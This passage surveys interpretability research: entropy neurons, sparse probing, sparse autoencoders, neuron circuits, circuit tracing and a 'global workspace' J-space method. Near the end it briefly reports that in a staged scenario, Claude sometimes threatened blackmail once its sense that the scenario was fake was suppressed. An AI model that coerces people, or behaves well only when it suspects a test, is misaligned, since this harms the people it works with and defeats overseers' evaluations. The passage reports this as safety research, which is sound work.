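| Suppression | Makes a group of next tokens less likely | Tokens with an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | Makes one part of the vocabulary more likely and the rest less likely | Tokens with and without a leading space |

Prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. A neuron that suppresses year tokens is most active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons moderate plausible but uncertain predictions.

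Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that switch off attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. Each head distributes a fixed total of attention over the earlier tokens. The marker at the start of a text contributes very little to a head's output, so the output shrinks as more attention goes to the marker. The neurons push attention towards it. When the researchers removed one such neuron's contribution to a head, less attention went to the marker and the head's output grew.

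A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), adds evidence that universal neurons are important. They appear early in training and become more numerous as it continues, and ablating them changes the model's predictions far more than ablating other neurons.

### How an entropy neuron changes confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had some of the largest weights in the model, yet its output had almost no direct effect on which token came next. This seemed puzzling because training penalizes large weights.

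The explanation lies in the model's final steps. The model first applies layer normalization (LayerNorm) to the vector $\mathbf{x}$ that comes out of the last layer, subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$ then turns the result into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

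$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{W}_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

Suppose $\mathbf{x}$ is (3, −3, 0, 0) and the unembedding matrix gives zero weight to the last two entries. Normalization divides by the standard deviation, 2.12, so the first entry becomes 1.41. If a neuron then adds (0, 0, 4, −4) to $\mathbf{x}$, the addition has no direct effect on the logits, but it raises the standard deviation to 3.54, so the first entry becomes 0.85 instead. This multiplies every logit by 0.6, so three tokens with logits of 5, 2.5 and 0 now have 3, 1.5 and 0. Their order is the same, but the probability of the top token falls from 92% to 79%.

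The neuron thus makes the model less confident without changing its preferred token. Gurnee and colleagues called it an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. When they fixed its activation at increasingly high values, the entropy rose much more than it did for 20 randomly chosen neurons, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A second neuron writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy. However, fixing an activation at an artificial value doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text. In some cases, a higher activation lowered the entropy.

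*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explained the mechanism more fully. Gurnee and Nanda were co-authors, but Bertsimas was not. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix almost ignores about a dozen of the 768 directions in the final vector, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to these. To test LayerNorm's role, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated this with LayerNorm's standard deviation held at its original value. The two results were about the same for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons, much of the effect on loss disappeared when the standard deviation was held fixed.

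They found entropy neurons in five model families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

Stolfo and colleagues also studied the neurons on repeated text, where a model can predict the next token with great confidence. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes more active on such text, and holding it at its earlier average lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron works as a hedge that slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

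Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a more drastic test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in GPT-2's normalization with a fixed number and briefly retrained the model. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the altered model. This is strong evidence that these neurons work through LayerNorm. The altered model was also overconfident, though Baroni and colleagues think the disabled entropy neurons explain only part of this.

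*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons in base models and in versions that had further training, so these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence between the two. They may also have effects beyond confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating entropy neurons was more likely than ablating random neurons to change whether a model relied on its prompt or on facts learned in training.

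### Space and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which became the fourth chapter of Gurnee's thesis, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, and trained a linear regression, or probe, to predict coordinates or dates from the running vector between layers. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variance in the location of places around the world, but only 36% for places within New York City. When they left a whole country out of the training data, the probe tended to place it in the right direction but at the wrong position, so part of the map came from the probe's own training. Changing the activation of a single "time neuron" could change the decade that a model predicted for a song, film or book, which suggests that the model uses some of this information. Later work offers a simpler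 explanation for much of the result. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduces much of it on the same datasets with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. The language models' remaining advantage was mostly in getting the right country or century. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), such maps arise because how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places. Being able to read location and date easily from the models is therefore weak evidence that they have a model of the world.

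### Which results used exact optimization

In the thesis abstract, Gurnee mentions optimal sparse methods only for the sparse probing study. The other two studies relied on correlations and ordinary regression.

Even in the 2023 paper, the main findings didn't depend on a proof of optimality. The context neurons are single neurons, for which a simple ranking works as well as an exact search. The comparison of model sizes used the adaptive thresholding heuristic, and the ablations and the random-mixture control involved no search over subsets of neurons. Exact optimization mattered for the comparison of selection methods and for the guarantees on small sets of neurons. It could have helped most with the falsehood result, by proving that no better small set existed among the candidates, but Gurnee and colleagues report no such proof.

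## What later interpretability research kept and what it changed

The sparse probing paper came out in May 2023. Within a year, much of mechanistic interpretability had moved from single neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a language model's activations in a more readable form. Researchers still used the *k*-sparse probe to test SAEs, but chose the probe's variables by simple ranking instead of exact optimization.

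### From neurons to learned dictionaries

An SAE turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer vector $\mathbf{z}$ with few nonzero entries, then rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from it:

$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is called a latent, and the latents together form a dictionary. The SAE is trained without labels to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping the number of active latents low. If four neurons represent six phrases in superposition, an SAE with at least six latents could learn a separate latent for each phrase.

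*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) credits two teams with showing the promise of sparse autoencoders in 2023, one led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and the other by Hoagy Cunningham. The MIT sparse probing paper also contributed to the field's move away from neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives three reasons for that move: neurons activate on many unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. It cites the MIT paper as evidence for the first.

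Gurnee soon found a problem with SAEs as well. In a March 2024 post, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, he replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with either an SAE's reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. If the SAE's errors were harmless noise, the two replacements should have had about the same effect. An SAE's reconstruction can therefore be close to the original activation and still lose something the model relies on. Gurnee did not know what caused the larger effect.

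### Sparse probing as a test of autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. Gurnee and colleagues suggested in 2023 that labelled probing datasets could help judge unsupervised methods. For example, if an SAE has a latent for French text, a probe that uses only that latent should detect French.

For a large test of this kind, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and used SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they ranked the latents by the size of their mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Their ranking method is nearly the same as the fastest serious method in Gurnee's 2023 comparison.

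They wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the choices. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression, and it did worse when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

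One latent illustrates the last problem. It separated English sentences containing "living room" from other sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase.

Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar effect when they combined latents from all the tokens in a text, which raised the share of datasets where SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the ordinary probes use all the tokens too, the share fell to 8.7%. They note that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a dictionary of a model's true features might improve probes only slightly.

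Sparse probing also became a standard score for comparing SAEs with each other. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, includes a *k*-sparse probing score that again selects latents by mean difference. *Feature Hedging* (2025), a study of how SAEs fail on correlated features, describes this score as building on Gurnee's work and mostly uses *k* = 1. *SAEBench* also uses *k*-sparse probes to look for absorption, where one latent activates in place of another on some inputs. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate latent for snakes activates instead.

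In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) computed the benchmark's scores five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With the original five probing datasets and *k* = 1, two SAEs had to differ by about 0.035 in accuracy for one run of each to distinguish them reliably. A newer version based on the 113 datasets required a difference of only 0.004. This version was the most reliable score in the audit, though it was still poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design.

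The 2023 proposal therefore succeeded, but without the exact solver. A practical reason is that OSP had improved on the mean difference by only about 0.01 in Gurnee's results. As with neurons, when a probe does badly, an exact search could still help show whether the SAE or the ranking is at fault.

The method probably reached SAE research through Nanda, who was the senior author of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and co-supervised *SAEBench*.

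### Neurons reconsidered

Some researchers have since returned to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE latents as the parts of a circuit, a small set of internal units sufficient to produce a behaviour. The main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

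They measured this preference, *m*, as the difference between the two words' logits. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{none}}},$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference when all the units are at their averages. If *m* is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit at its average and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95.

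A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness. Setting those neurons to their averages, with the rest of the model intact, almost removed the preference. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had missed this for two reasons. First, most had used the output of an MLP layer, after the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the neurons themselves. This fits the 2023 random-mixture control, in which real neurons predicted phrases better than mixtures did. Second, earlier researchers had used a noisier estimate of each unit's contribution to the answer. Arora and colleagues used a better estimate and kept the highest-scoring neurons, so they too selected units by ranking.

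The new result weakens the 2024 paper's inference from the rarity of universal neurons to the conclusion that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. It doesn't contradict the finding that universal neurons are rare, because the two studies measured different things. Gurnee and colleagues counted the neurons that have a close counterpart in a model trained from another seed, while Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that is enough for one task in one model. A neuron can be essential to a circuit without having a counterpart elsewhere, and it can have other roles in other texts.

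Small circuits can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness on the same task, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In late 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. He blamed older network designs and weak tools for much of the apparent disorder in InceptionV1, an image model that early interpretability researchers studied closely. In newer designs trained on the same data, he found that nearly all the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argued in a companion paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

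inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that the sparsity figures in that paper came from one model, and tested 23 others or related ones by the same criterion. The question was how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, yet a researcher has more neurons to explain.

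Shone and Dunlap offer a way to reconcile the two sides by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output, not only at what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. A list of texts that activate it would look incoherent, but its effect is the same in both cases. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "prime factors" neuron of 2023 could still be polysemantic in the original sense, because that definition concerns what activates a neuron across many texts.

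In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but about as good at steering as trained methods. To read what neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and others had published at Anthropic a few months earlier.

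### Circuit tracing at Anthropic

Gurnee's first major project at Anthropic used learned features instead of neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, with Gurnee as one of eight core contributors. It works in four steps:

1. Train a sparse network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
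2. Run the model on a prompt, and hold its attention patterns and normalization at the values they take there. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear and easy to calculate.
3. Draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt and the likely outputs. The connections show how strongly each node affects others. Further nodes stand for the transcoder's errors. Remove whatever contributes little to the answer.
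4. Suppress or strengthen some features in the original model, and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published the same day, applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas, then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers compare an attribution graph to a wiring diagram of a brain.

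Researchers use a probe to locate information about a label they have chosen. In circuit tracing, they start from one prompt and look for the features that produced the answer, including features they hadn't thought of. Circuit tracing also routinely includes a causal test, which sparse probing lacks unless the researcher adds an ablation. However, circuit tracing takes much more work per finding. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that a circuit takes a few hours of human effort to understand, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

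Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 23 neurons by hand from 257 with high scores, and these 23 fell into six groups matching those in the Anthropic study. Suppressing the neurons for Texas made the model name other states' capitals. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran their full tracing method with neurons in place of transcoder features. It is therefore unclear how much the learned features improved the result.

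### From counting characters to a workspace

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, from October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. Sparse features partly described how it represents this count, with different features active at different ranges. The underlying representation is a curve in a low-dimensional space, which attention heads rotate to compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model.

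A short list of active features can therefore make a simple mechanism look complicated. An earlier example comes from Gurnee's time at MIT, though not from his work with Bertsimas. In 2024, Joshua Engels, Gurnee, Tegmark and others showed that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Gurnee also contributed shorter notes to two 2025 issues of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The September issue has one by Adam Jermyn and Gurnee on features and learning from examples in a prompt, and the November issue has one by Purvi Goel, Gurnee and others on "harm pressure" in multiple-choice questions. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

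The largest project so far is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published on 6 July 2026. In slides on the paper, Liang (2026) lists 16 authors, with Gurnee first and Kantamneni among them. The list does not include Bertsimas or Nanda.

The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each word in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. For layer $\ell$, the team computed how a small change to the running vector $\mathbf{h}$ at position *t* affects the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$, and averaged this over positions and a thousand prompts:

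$$\mathbf{J}_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The rows of $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{J}_\ell$ are the directions for the words. If $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ leaves vectors unchanged, the method is the same as the logit lens, an older technique that multiplies an internal vector directly by the unembedding matrix. Gurnee had used the same calculation at MIT to see which next tokens a neuron makes more likely.

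To list the concepts active at one moment, the team approximates the running vector by a combination of at most *k* word directions $\mathbf{v}_j$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{c}\ge 0}\ \Big\lVert \mathbf{h}-\sum_j c_j\mathbf{v}_j\Big\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert_0\le k.$$

The team usually sets *k* to 25 or less, because they observed about that many directions meaningfully active at a time. The set of all such combinations is the J-space. Limiting the number of directions is a cardinality constraint like the one in the 2023 paper, but the team uses gradient pursuit, a fast approximate method. It adds directions step by step, based on how well they match what is still unexplained, without a proof that the final set is the best.

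The team prefers this to a simple ranking because many word directions overlap. Suppose "soccer" has the direction (1, 0), "football" (0.96, 0.28) and "referee" (0, 1), and the running vector is (2, 1). Ranking by dot product gives football 2.2, soccer 2 and referee 1. The top two are near-duplicates, and no nonnegative combination of them equals (2, 1). A pursuit method takes "football" first and then "referee", which together reproduce the vector exactly. The ranking fails for the same reason as in the example with neurons A, B and C.

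The team then tested whether the model uses these directions. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the J-space, the model reported rugby. In a larger version, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

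Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the team removed the most active J-space contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero. The method also has a safety use. In a staged scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the team suppressed such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it never did otherwise.

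This application fits a wider change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

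### Shared ideas and their other sources

In his work at both MIT and Anthropic, Gurnee sought to explain large models using few enough parts for a person to read. Bertsimas similarly defined interpretability by the number of terms in a formula. But Anthropic had reached sparse dictionaries by another route before Gurnee joined. Its researchers published a study of superposition in toy models in 2022 and their first SAE results on a language model in October 2023. Kantamneni and colleagues trace dictionary learning on language data to 2018 work by Sanjeev Arora and others on words with several meanings.

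The causal tests also have other sources. Arora and colleagues cite intervention experiments on language models going back to 2018, and Bertsimas and Gurnee's 2022 paper on equations of motion contains nothing similar. The comparison with biology appears in the title of Gurnee's thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*, but Olah and others had compared the study of neural networks to cell biology in 2020. The workspace paper takes its central idea from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, responded with a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

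Bertsimas's best-documented influence is through the 2023 paper, which cites his work for exact selection. Later SAE researchers cite the paper for *k*-sparse probing, but they replaced exact selection, the part that came from Bertsimas, with a ranking that resembles what researchers did with single neurons before 2023. In Gurnee's later work, the closest mathematical match to Bertsimas's methods is the limit on the number of directions in the J-space. Someone who had spent years on best-subset problems might naturally define it that way, but signal processing, where gradient pursuit comes from, has long used the same constraint for sparse approximation.
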